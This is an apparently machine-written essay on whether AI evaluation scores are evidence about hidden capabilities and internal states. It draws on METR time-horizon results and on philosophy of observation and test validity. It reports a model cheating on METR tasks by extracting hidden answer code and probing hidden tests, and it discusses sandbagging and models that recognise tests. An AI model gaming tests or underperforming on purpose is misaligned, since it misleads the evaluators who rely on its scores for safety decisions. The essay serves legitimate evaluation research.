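# Observability of latent capabilities and internal states in AI evaluation

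## Hidden quantities and reported results in an AI evaluation

Developers run evaluations, or tests, of AI systems before releasing them, outside organisations run others to look for dangerous abilities, and lawmakers have started to rely on them. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) notes that the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) in several key provisions. An evaluation produces a record of the system's outputs and a figure computed from that record. Readers of the figure usually care about properties that nobody sees directly, such as what the system could do with better tools, what it represents internally while it works, or whether it is treating the situation as a test.

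If a language model answers 100 hard questions and a grader marks 45 of the answers correct, the evaluator's published score of 45% is the reported result. A latent quantity is any property of the model that the evaluator does not see directly. One kind is a latent capability, which is what the model could do under suitable conditions and may be more than it did on this test. Another is an internal state, which is what the model represents during a run, for instance that a question contains a trick.

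Testers themselves distinguish between performance and capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network and let OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra attack it. The model broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute still described its results as the minimum the models can do, and thought their real capabilities probably went further.

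### From weights to a published figure

The chain that ends in "45%" starts with the model's weights, the numbers set by training, of which there are often hundreds of billions. Anyone with access to the model can read every one. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, classes this as direct measurement, like reading a voltage from an instrument, but adds that the raw values may mean little for capability without further interpretation. The choice of model can change the figure at this step. Companies release several versions under similar names, some with extra training or safeguards. Carro and colleagues therefore want an evaluation to state the version, whether it is a fine-tuned variant (one trained further from the original) and, where possible, the architecture. The Astra models in the British test lacked the guardrails against cyberattacks that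 public versions have. A public version might refuse the same task and score zero even though its hacking ability is intact.

A network processes a question by combining it with the weights in successive layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate results are its activations. These depend on the whole input, including the wording around the question. Evaluators normally put each question into a template, which may include worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Changing the template changes the activations and sometimes the answer. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools or further training to bring out what a model can do. Two evaluators with the same weights and the same 100 questions could easily publish different figures because one put more work into elicitation.

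Researchers also look for internal states in a model's activations. They often train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether the statement given to the model is true. A probe used this way is a readout, meaning a procedure whose output is used to infer the value of a latent quantity. The test is also a readout when someone uses its score to judge how capable the model is.

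The model uses its last layer of activations to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is roughly a word or a piece of one. Software then draws a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. If the draw is at all random, the same model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, describes how an agent built on GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So luck in the draw affected results a good deal on some tasks and not at all on others. METR runs each task six times.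 It also checks whether the model had enough tokens, since running out partway through a solution causes a failure that has little to do with skill.

A scoring rule turns a model's text or code into marks. If the answer key has "0.5" and the rule requires an exact match, "1/2" counts as wrong, and fixing the rule might raise the score from 45 to 48 without changing the model. Carro and colleagues distinguish the evaluation criterion, such as correctness, from the metric, the mathematical function that quantifies it. They warn that people who conflate the two can no longer ask whether the metric suits the criterion. Open-ended work needs a human or AI judge, and an AI judge may favour its own outputs or those of a closely related model. For its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations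 and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result depends on the researchers' standard of usefulness as well as on the models.

Finally, the evaluator summarizes the results, deciding which faulty questions to drop, whether to report an average over runs or the best run, and how to express uncertainty. If the 100 questions are a random sample from a larger pool, a 95% confidence interval around 45% runs from about 35% to 55%. That interval accounts for chance in which questions were sampled, but not for a bad template, a strict answer key or a version of the model that refuses. Perrier applies a distinction from measurement theory, in which the raw benchmark score is an instrument indication and the capability inferred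 from it is a measurement outcome. A statistical model has to connect the two.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published a case in which one scoring decision changed a model's time horizon by a factor of more than twenty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.

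To compute it, METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks the geometric mean of the successful human times becomes the task's length. METR then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success, which falls as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

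Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t = h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

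The time horizon h depends on many choices, even apart from any cheating. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 by adding 73 tasks and removing 15. It also updated 53 tasks, some with new estimates of how long they take humans. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reports. The type of task matters even more. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times below those for software and research tasks.

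METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than from any other public model it had run on its ReAct harness, the software that gives a model tools and lets it act step by step. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways, each treating the runs with cheating differently.

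| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given; far beyond the range METR trusts |

Every row uses the same weights, tasks and recorded runs, and only the treatment of the cheating runs differs. The lowest and highest estimates are a factor of about 24 apart, while METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to wearing boots on a bathroom scale. The boots should add a little to the reading, but if they take it from 130 pounds to over 3,000, the scale is suspect. METR took much the same view and said that none of the three numbers was a robust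 measurement of Sol's capabilities.

None of the three ways to score a cheating run seems clearly right. Counting it as a failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the task, but Sol may have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly and taken a shortcut anyway, in which case 11.3 hours underestimates what it could do. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it never did. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative. All three results also depend on a second latent quantity, the model's tendency to cheat, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often that tendency shows.

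METR judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It cited other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and relied little on the time horizon itself.

### When a result is evidence

"Evidence" needs a definition tight enough to apply to cases like these. A result E is evidence for hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H2 when E is more probable if H1 is true than if H2 is true:

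P(E | H1) > P(E | H2)

The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 1 means that the result favors neither hypothesis. The confidence anyone should have in H1 after seeing the result also depends on how plausible H1 was beforehand.

The model answered 45 of the 100 questions correctly. Suppose H1 is that it has a 45% chance of answering any question of this kind correctly, and H2 is that the chance is 60%. The probability of exactly 45 correct answers is about 8% under H1 and a little under 0.1% under H2. The result is about 96 times as probable under H1, which is strong evidence for H1 over H2.

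A third hypothesis is that the model could answer 60% of such questions, but something in its prompt or training makes it fail a quarter of the ones it could have got right. (Researchers call this sandbagging when the underperformance is strategic or trained.) Three quarters of 60% is 45%, so this model also has a 45% chance of answering each question correctly, and the likelihood ratio between it and the plain 45% model is exactly 1. The test result is therefore strong evidence against a model that performs at its full 60% ability, but it can't distinguish a 60% model that underperforms in this way from a plain 45% model.

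An evaluator who is unsure whether the model holds back has to average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks that a 60% model would have a one-in-ten chance of performing like a 45% model, and that a 45% model would not underperform at all. The likelihood ratio in favour of 45% capability then drops from about 96 to about 9. The same marks are now weaker evidence about capability because of an assumption that they do not test.

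With that definition, we can distinguish three claims that people often make together about a latent quantity and a result.

One claim is that the quantity influences the result, meaning that changing the quantity while holding the rest of the chain fixed would change the figure, or at least the probabilities of the possible figures. In the example, capability influences the score even when the model holds back, since a model that could answer 80% of the questions but failed a quarter of those would average 60%. Sol's tendency to cheat also influenced its time horizon. Neither fact means that anyone could work out the hidden quantity from the published number.

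A result is evidence about a hidden quantity when it is more probable under one value of that quantity than under another, so its worth as evidence depends on which values are compared. Even when the quantity influences the result, the result may not distinguish between two particular values. For example, a score of 45% does not distinguish a model doing its best from a more capable one that holds back to get the same score. A result can also be evidence about a quantity that did not influence it. A high score on a mathematics test may be good evidence that a model is strong in physics, because the same training tends to improve both, although the model's knowledge of physics did not contribute to the mathematics score.

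People also speak as if the hidden quantity were part of the evaluator's evidence. Her evidence consists of the answers, the marks, the logs and perhaps a file of recorded activations, and she infers the model's capability from these. A safety document that takes "the model can solve 45% of such problems" as a starting point is therefore treating an inference as data. This mistake is easier to make with internal states, because part of what goes on inside a model can be recorded. Even when an evaluator has saved every activation from a run, she may still have to infer that those activations represent a suspicion of being tested, using a readout that may or may not be sound.

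A result can give evidence about a quantity without settling its value. The 45 correct answers favour a 45% chance over a 48% chance by a ratio of only about 1.2, though a few thousand more questions would separate the two. No number of further questions under the same conditions would separate a model that can answer only 45% from one that can answer 60% but holds back to 45%, because each possible set of marks has the same probability under either model. A hidden quantity can therefore influence a result without the result determining its value or even giving evidence about it. This raises the question of when a reported result does give evidence about a hidden quantity that can influence it.

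## Philosophical accounts of observation and evidence

Since long before anyone evaluated a language model, philosophers of science have disagreed about what it takes to observe something and what it takes to have evidence about it. Their examples are electrons, blood cells and the centre of the sun, which nobody perceives directly but which scientists claim to know about through instruments. A person can have good evidence of something without observing it, as when a hiker finds a bear's tracks but never sees the bear.

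### Unaided perception

Bas van Fraassen ties observation to what human beings can perceive without instruments. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he defends constructive empiricism, the view that science aims at theories that are true about what is observable, and that accepting a theory involves believing only its claims about observable things. On this view, a physicist could design experiments using the theory of electrons and remain agnostic about whether electrons exist.

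The view depends heavily on the word "observable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* gives van Fraassen's rough guide: a thing is observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it if it were present to us. "We" are the community whose science is in question. Science has to find out what members of that community can perceive, because the human organism is, in van Fraassen's phrase, "a certain kind of measuring apparatus" with its own limits. Votsis repeats the phrase in *Grounded Empiricism*.

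By this standard, the moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could go there and see them unaided, even though almost everyone on Earth needs a telescope. A blood platelet is unobservable because it is too small to see with the naked eye from any distance. Van Fraassen makes the same point with a jet's vapour trail and an electron's track in a cloud chamber. Similar physical processes produce both, but someone who follows the vapour trail can eventually see the jet, while nobody can see the electron.

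Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, compares the image in a microscope to a rainbow. Two people looking at a rainbow place it at different spots against the clouds, so there is no coloured arch there, yet a camera also captures it. He calls the rainbow a public hallucination. He accepts that a microscope image, unlike a rainbow, could be a picture of a real thing. But the viewer has to postulate the correspondence between the image and a cell, and can't check it the way one can check a tree's reflection in a lake by looking at the tree.

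Paul Churchland objected that van Fraassen's distinction between observable and unobservable things puts too much weight on an accident. People can control where they are but not how big they are, and it's unclear why that should decide what they may believe in. Van Fraassen replied that the distinction matters for our attitude to theories but doesn't mark a difference between the things themselves. This answers the charge that he makes reality depend on eyesight, but it does less to explain why we should trust a thoroughly tested instrument less than an eye.

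In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), Grover Maxwell denies that there is a principled line between observable and unobservable entities. He imagines a scientist called Jones who lives before microscopes and blames disease on "crobes" too small to see. Jones's disinfectants cut the death rate by 40 percent in ten years, but philosophers of the day still insist that crobes are unobservable in principle, and some call them convenient fictions. Then someone invents the microscope, and scientists can see the crobes.

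Maxwell's main argument uses a series that runs from looking through a vacuum to looking through a windowpane, spectacles, binoculars, a low-power microscope and a high-power microscope. If looking through glass turns observation into inference, then a person indoors can only infer that it is raining until she opens the window. Molecules form a similar series, from hydrogen to a diamond that anyone can hold. Maxwell also rejects the claim that some things are unobservable "in principle", because what counts as unobservable depends on current theory and on our present senses, and a human mutant might be born who could see ultraviolet light.

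The series does show that any exact boundary is partly a matter of convenience, but van Fraassen never needed an exact one. He replies that almost every distinction we make divides a continuum. He would not mind much if someone counted things seen through optical microscopes as observable, so long as things detected only with electron microscopes still counted as unobservable.

### Microscopes and intervention

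Ian Hacking thought that philosophers on both sides knew too little about microscopes. Ernst Abbe showed in 1873 that a light microscope forms its image by recombining diffracted light, so a powerful microscope works differently from a magnifying glass, and Maxwell's series is not continuous. In his chapter *Microscopes* (1983), Hacking asks how biologists tell a real structure from an artifact, a feature produced by the instrument or by preparing the specimen. Xavier Bichat, who founded the study of living tissue, banned microscopes from his laboratory in 1800, and Hacking thinks he was right, because they mostly showed artifacts.

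Biologists now have better ways to check, one of which is to intervene. A biologist can push a tiny glass needle through a cell wall while watching through the microscope, turn a screw on a plunger visible to the naked eye, and watch fluid come out inside the cell. She learns to see with the microscope by doing things under it. If a supposed part of the cell responds as it should when she acts on it, she has a reason to believe it exists that looking alone would not give her.

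Another check is to use a second instrument that works differently. Electron microscopes show small dots in blood platelets, called dense bodies, which could have been artifacts. Hacking's mentor Richard Skaer expected to prove that they were. He placed the platelets on a metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could photograph the same spot with an electron microscope and then with a fluorescence microscope. Both microscopes showed the dots in the same arrangement, and he changed his mind. Electron transmission and fluorescence are almost unrelated physical processes, so Hacking argues that it would be a preposterous coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

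The grid itself provides a third argument. Its makers draw it large in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Under a dozen kinds of microscope, the tiny disc shows the letters that they drew. So here people know what is on the specimen because they put it there, and can test the microscopes against it. (Hacking admits that microscopes also help to confirm that the manufacturing works, so this argument leans on the previous one.)

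Hacking calls agreement between instruments an excellent but not conclusive reason for belief, and he concedes that saying we "see" neutrinos does nothing to prove that they exist. An agnostic could accept every micrograph and still not believe in dense bodies. On intervention, *Constructive Empiricism and Anti-Realism* agrees with Hacking that using an entity in research commits a scientist to believing in it, but objects that he never said why. The argument from coincidence also depends on differences between the instruments, because two instruments with the same flaw could agree and both be wrong.

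### Observing the centre of the sun

Shapere (1982), in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy*, separates observation from perception altogether. On his analysis, someone directly observes an object when two conditions hold:

1. An appropriate receptor receives information.
2. That information comes from the object to the receptor without interference.

A receptor can be an eye or a tank of cleaning fluid. Current physics determines which receptors are appropriate and what counts as interference.

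Shapere's example is the solar neutrino experiment. Nuclear reactions at the centre of the sun release most of their energy as photons, but the sun is so dense that a photon takes about 10,000 years to reach the surface, as the physicist Paul Langacker explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The Particle Sleuths*. After that many collisions, it carries little information about the reaction that produced it. Astronomers who have only sunlight to study must therefore infer conditions at the centre from the light of the outer layers. The same reactions also emit neutrinos, particles that interact so rarely with matter that they leave the sun at once and reach the Earth in about eight minutes.

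To detect solar neutrinos, Raymond Davis filled a tank with roughly 380,000 litres of chlorine-rich dry-cleaning fluid, deep in a South Dakota gold mine where the rock blocked most cosmic rays. Very occasionally, a neutrino turned a chlorine atom into radioactive argon. Davis's team flushed out the argon with helium and counted the atoms as they decayed. The physicists perceived only the output of a counter. Yet by Shapere's analysis they directly observed the centre of the sun, because the tank was a suitable receptor and the neutrinos had come straight to it.

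To reach that conclusion, the physicists needed theories of the reactions in the sun, how neutrinos travel, and how they react with chlorine. Shapere regards such background information as part of how science extends what it can observe, but it can be wrong. Davis found only about a third of the neutrinos that the theory predicted, and physicists eventually established that many of them change on the way into types that his tank could not detect. He had detected neutrinos from the centre of the sun, but his count understated how many had left it.

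Linden (1992), in *Shapere on Observation*, objects that Shapere's examples are probabilistic but his definition of direct observation is absolute, requiring that information arrive without interference. A neutrino has a small chance of interacting before it leaves the sun, and a photon's collisions are also a matter of chance. Linden considers three features of the examples that might support the definition and concludes that only the amount the information changes in transmission plausibly can. Direct observation then becomes a matter of degree. Linden argues that information could meet even this revised standard without anyone having observed its source.

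Another question is which object the information is about. In *A Causal-Pluralist Metatheory of Observation*, Pessoa (2019) allows an observer to pick any stage of the causal chain as the object. Someone watching a lunar eclipse may be observing the moon, the sun that lights it or, if she attends to the reddish tint, the Earth's atmosphere. But Pessoa requires the chain to end in a conscious observer. If a satellite records gamma rays and explodes before sending the data home, he says no observation took place, while other philosophers would call it an "impersonal" observation.

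### Observability in several dimensions

A yes-or-no concept of observation seems less useful once the amount of alteration matters, and Peter Kosso gave it up. Kosso's *Dimensions of observability* (1988) analyses observability in terms of the information people can receive by interacting with objects, and relies on established scientific theories to describe the interaction and the information it carries. To observe an object is always to learn that it has some property, so the same object can be easy to observe in one respect and hard in another.

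Kosso's dimensions cover how immediately and how directly the information reaches the observer through the chain of interactions, how much interpretation the final signal needs, and how independent that interpretation is of the claim under investigation. Brain scans show why it helps to keep these apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* describes how functional magnetic resonance imaging works:

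- Magnetic pulses make protons in the blood and elsewhere in the body emit radio signals, which the scanner picks up.
- Software uses the rate at which the signals fade to estimate how much oxygen the blood carries at each point.
- Further assumptions about blood flow turn the oxygen levels into estimates of neural activity, and the software colours the image accordingly.

The radio signals rate highly on immediacy and directness because they interact with the equipment itself. Neural activity is several steps further back, and inferring it from the signals takes a great deal of interpretation. How independent that interpretation is of the hypothesis being tested depends on the study. A study of memory can rely on the assumption that active neurons receive more oxygenated blood, but a researcher could not use the finished image to test that assumption.

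Kosso holds that some dimensions of observability matter more than others for what we can know. Independence is probably the most important, because a long chain of well-understood steps can still contradict a hypothesis, but a chain that presupposes the hypothesis cannot, however short it is. The approach's weakness is that it gives no way to weigh one dimension against another. If a readout is direct but needs heavy interpretation, the approach describes the problem well but provides no threshold for deciding whether to trust the readout.

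### Data and phenomena

Bogen and Woodward (1988) argue in *Saving the Phenomena* that the debate over what is observable distracts from how scientists reason. They distinguish data, such as photographs from a particle detector or error rates in a psychology experiment, from phenomena, such as proton decay or a regular effect in human memory. Scientists can usually observe data, and they use data to detect phenomena, which they usually cannot observe. Theories explain the phenomena rather than the data.

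Their example is the melting point of lead. An experimenter puts powdered lead in a thin tube with a temperature sensor on the outside, and takes a reading when the tube changes colour. The sensor is never at exactly the same temperature as the lead, and the experimenter never notices the change at exactly the right moment, so repeated readings scatter. If the errors are independent, about equal in size and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, the mean of the readings is a good estimate of the melting point. The experimenter reports something like 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees, though she may never have seen a reading of 327.5. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but not why a particular reading came out as it did.

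A test score works in a similar way. The marks are data, and the phenomenon of interest is how well the model can answer such questions. But the assumption about errors is much less safe here, because when a model holds back, the resulting errors all lower its score. Woodward (1989) argues that worries about artifacts arise mainly for claims about phenomena. The data themselves, such as what a thermometer displayed or which answers a model gave, are seldom in much doubt.

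*Making contact with observations* disputes the claim that theories do not account for data. Using the melting point of lead as one of its cases, it argues that theories do predict readings when combined with suitable auxiliary hypotheses, for instance about the thermometer. This seems right as far as it goes, and it also holds for evaluations, where a claim about capability predicts a score only with assumptions about the prompt, the grader and the model's effort. McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, raises a different problem. Bogen and Woodward describe phenomena both as parts of the world that do not depend on the investigator and as patterns in data. But any data set contains many patterns, and an investigator has to decide which of them correspond to phenomena.

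### What counts as evidence

None of these accounts says how strongly data support a hypothesis. Bayesians do. On their view a person has a degree of confidence in each hypothesis, and when she learns E she should update by the rule

P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The likelihood ratio is important because the odds between two hypotheses change by exactly that factor. The rule applies to any E, whether a thermometer reading or a set of marks, but it does not determine what makes E part of a person's evidence.

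Richard Jeffrey thought that people often learn nothing for certain. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight may come away 70% confident that it is green. Jeffrey's rule lets her use that, where q is her new confidence in E:

P_new(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E)

If someone is 70% confident that a piece of cloth is green, and green cloth has a 40% chance of selling tomorrow while any other colour has an 80% chance, she should be 52% confident that it will sell tomorrow. Jeffrey holds that people should assign probability 1 only to logical truths, which van Fraassen thinks would take twenty-odd years of strict spiritual discipline.

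In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson argues that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. He reasons that evidence has to consist of propositions, because we use it to rule out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it and to choose hypotheses that explain it. A true, well-supported belief is not enough to count as evidence. Suppose someone watches a film of balls being drawn from a bag and sees a red ball every time. She justifiably concludes that the next ball, which she hasn't seen yet, was also red, and she is right. Her evidence is still consistent with the next ball having been black, but not with the first ball having been black, because she knows the colour of the first ball and has only a good guess about the next one.

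On Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows, a fact nobody knows is nobody's evidence, even if it affected what people do know. Many philosophers find the view's treatment of deception hard to accept. Suppose two evaluators have identical screens, but one screen shows what a model did and the other shows a plausible fake. Everything looks the same to both evaluators, and they reason equally well. According to Williamson, they still have different evidence, because one knows what the model did and the other knows only what her screen displayed. He accepts the consequence that people cannot always tell what their evidence is.

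### A model that represents a test

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 questions about computer security and saves its activations. On some of the questions, the model internally represents the situation as a test, which makes its answers more cautious and lowers its score. A colleague has trained a probe on examples labelled "test" or "ordinary use", but nobody has run it on the saved activations yet. Whether real models behave this way is a question for experiments. None of these philosophers was writing about language models, so what follows extends their views to a new case.

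For van Fraassen, nobody has observed the model's representation of tests, and running the probe will not change that. The probe will produce a number on a screen, which is a new phenomenon for a theory to account for. The evaluator can accept the theory that the model represents tests and use it to predict cautious answers, while staying agnostic about whether it is true. Maxwell would see no principled break between reading the model's answers, its activations and the probe's output. For him, whether the state exists does not depend on the tools people currently have for detecting it.

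Under Shapere's analysis, the directness of observation differs at each link in the chain. Software copies activations exactly, with less interference than any neutrino detector could achieve. (Pessoa would add that the file contains no observation until someone looks at it.) But the evaluator wants to know whether those activations represent a test, which requires background theory. Davis could interpret neutrinos using a detailed theory of the sun. Nobody has a comparable theory of what patterns of activation mean in a large language model, so an exact copy of the activations is not a direct observation of the representation. The published score is even less direct, since it combines the effect of the representation with the effects of the model's skill and the grader's rules.

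Hacking would want researchers to intervene on the model. If altering the activations thought to represent being tested makes the model less cautious, while similar alterations elsewhere have no effect, the researchers have begun to do what a biologist does when she injects a cell under a microscope. Hacking would also ask for a second, unrelated method. Another probe trained on the same labelled examples would not qualify, since both probes could have learned to detect exam-style formatting. In Kosso's terms, the problem is whether the interpretation is independent of the claim being tested. If whoever labelled the examples did so by assuming that the model notices obvious tests, the probe's output is weak evidence that it does.

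Bogen and Woodward would treat the activations and the probe's outputs as data. The phenomenon would be the model's stable tendency to represent certain inputs as tests. Researchers could estimate this tendency from many runs after ruling out artifacts such as formatting. Bogen and Woodward's account is less suited to asking what the model represented on one occasion, because that is more like a single thermometer reading than a stable phenomenon such as the melting point of lead.

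A Bayesian who had no reason to expect a higher score would learn little about the representation from the score alone, since a weaker model could have scored the same. Suppose a probe flags 90% of the questions on which the representation is present and 20% of those on which it is absent. An evaluator who initially assigned a 50% probability to the representation being present on a given question should raise it to about 82% if the probe flags that question.

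Williamson could agree with all that arithmetic. He would dispute any claim that, because the representation influenced the answers the evaluator scored, it had been part of her evidence from the start. Before the probe ran, she knew the answers and the marks. Afterwards she also knows that the probe flagged the question. At 82% confidence she still does not know that the model represented the question as a test, so this is a conclusion from her evidence, not yet part of it.

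## Criteria for linking a hidden quantity to a test result

A linkage criterion is a condition that must hold between a latent quantity, such as a model's capability, and a test result before an evaluator uses the result as evidence about that quantity. Psychologists have proposed such criteria for intelligence tests, statisticians for evidence in general, and metrologists (people who study measurement itself) for thermometers and clocks, but there is no agreed list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports little consensus among philosophers even on which conditions make measurement possible.

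Five conditions recur often enough to be worth comparing, and a simple model makes the comparison easier. Suppose a language model could answer a share c of a large pool of hard questions if it tried, but withholds the right answer on a share w of those. It gets none of the other questions right, even by luck. The share it can expect to get right is then

s = c(1 − w)

A model with c = 0.9 that withholds half of what it knows (the withholding model) will average 45 out of 100, the same as a model with c = 0.45 that withholds nothing (the weak model).

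### Causes and correlations

In psychology, whether a test measures a hidden quantity is a question of validity. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test's outcomes. By this definition, an intelligence test is valid if intelligence exists and variation in it produces variation in scores.

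Causal accounts of measurement require the hidden quantity to cause the test result, because two quantities can correlate without either measuring the other. Borsboom, in his dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, points out that height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, yet nobody uses a weighing scale to measure height. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning probably correlate perfectly, because both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance from the observer, but an instrument that records thunder doesn't measure lightning. Correlation can also be absent when measurement is working well. If every rod in a pile has the same length, ruler readings can't correlate with length across the pile, even though the ruler works.

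When the causal claim is true, people can use differences in scores to learn about differences in the attribute. Borsboom deliberately limits validity to whether a test measures the right attribute, and treats how well it does so as a separate, technical question. On his view, validity therefore does not come in degrees, and an unreliable or biased test can still be valid.

A test can be valid by this definition and still be misread. The imaginary test of 100 questions is valid for both capability and withholding. For the withholding model, raising c by 0.1 would add 5 marks on average, and lowering w by 0.1 would add 9. Someone who reads its 45 marks as a capability of 0.45 underestimates its capability by a factor of two.

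Borsboom and colleagues conclude that researchers should study the processes by which the attribute affects the score. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, had recommended something similar, along with many other methods. If students taking a mathematics test often misread the questions, a low score does not imply that they are weak at mathematics. A study of one US Navy aptitude test found that it drew on two different abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. Evaluators of language models can study these processes by reading transcripts, and they should interpret a low score differently if the model misread many of the questions.

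### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl are mainly concerned with attributes for which no single outside standard is adequate. They call such an attribute a construct and place it in a nomological network, a system of laws that connect constructs to one another and to observable things.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" gives the example of a test, X, that supposedly measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation alone could also mean that X measures academic ambition. But X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. If the current theory of anxiety predicts this pattern, the anxiety interpretation becomes much more credible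 than the ambition one.

A network can also support inferences that no simple criterion would. On the "psychopathic deviate" scale of a well-known personality test, Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. Clinicians who knew the test would also expect professional actors to score high, and a study confirmed that they did. Cronbach and Meehl suggest that it would be hard to write a description of outward behaviour that covers both groups, though a rough theory of the trait does.

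Borsboom objects that psychology has no networks detailed enough to pick out one attribute. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behaviour, many other attributes fit the description too. He also objects that the network account never requires the attribute to exist, and he can't see how a test could measure attitudes to nuclear energy if there are no attitudes. Cronbach and Meehl had partly conceded this, writing that psychologists will be able to say what anxiety is once they know all the laws involving it, and that the concept stays vague until then. Borsboom considers vagueness the lesser problem, because even a clear description is no use if it fits too many things. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, says that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity, so nobody knows how valid many popular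 measures are.

Later theorists stopped treating validity as a property of the test itself. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) traces this change to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. For Messick, validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the inferences people draw from scores and the uses they make of them. He thought some constructs refer to real traits, while other useful constructs have no counterpart in reality. Kane asks test users to write down an interpretive argument, which lists the inferences that lead from the score to a conclusion and then to any decision, and to examine each inference against plausible alternatives. How much evidence they need depends on the interpretation. Twenty questions on statistical hypothesis testing need fairly little evidence to serve as a measure of achievement in one course, but much more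 to support a broader conclusion.

Borsboom replies that Messick has described validation, which is an activity, and that validity is the property this activity is supposed to detect. A test can be valid before anyone validates it, just as a claim can be true before anyone checks it. *Validity and Truth*, which Borsboom wrote earlier with van Heerden and Mellenbergh, argued that whether IQ tests measure intelligence depends partly on which theory of measurement one chooses, and that logic and data do not settle that choice. To their surprise, this supported Messick's view that validity involves norms and values. Borsboom says in his dissertation that he no longer accepts that conclusion.

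Philosophers have since taken positions in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anna Alexandrova holds that construct validation is justified in principle because it checks a measure against theory and background knowledge. But she objects that researchers who measure happiness often avoid theorizing about it and appeal to respondents' folk beliefs instead, which defeats the purpose of validation.

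Borsboom seems right about what validity requires, since argument can't make a test sensitive to something that doesn't exist. But his definition gives an evaluator little help in interpreting a score of 45%, and Kane's procedure is more useful here. To claim that the model answered 45 of these questions correctly, the evaluator needs only the log and a sound answer key. To claim that it can answer at least about 45% of such questions, the evaluator also needs a fair sample of questions and an absence of cheating. To claim that it can't answer many more than 45%, the evaluator needs all of this and a reason to think that w is close to zero. Safety decisions often depend on that last claim, but the test provides no evidence that w is close to zero.

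### Differences in probability

Statisticians can use a probabilistic criterion, which is the definition of evidence given earlier. It requires only that the result be more probable under some values of the hidden quantity than under others, so the quantity doesn't have to cause the result. A scale reading of 110 kilograms is evidence that the person being weighed is tall, even though the scale doesn't measure height.

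This condition is too weak, because nearly every result meets it for nearly every quantity. The psychologist J. P. Guilford wrote in 1946 that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. In the social sciences, almost everything correlates with almost everything else. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom and colleagues point out that if a test measures an attribute whenever the average score rises with it, then any test measures an indefinite number of attributes. Some statistical models avoid this by requiring that the score depend on one latent variable and, once that variable is fixed, on nothing else. The imaginary test fails this stricter condition for capability, because withholding also affects the marks.

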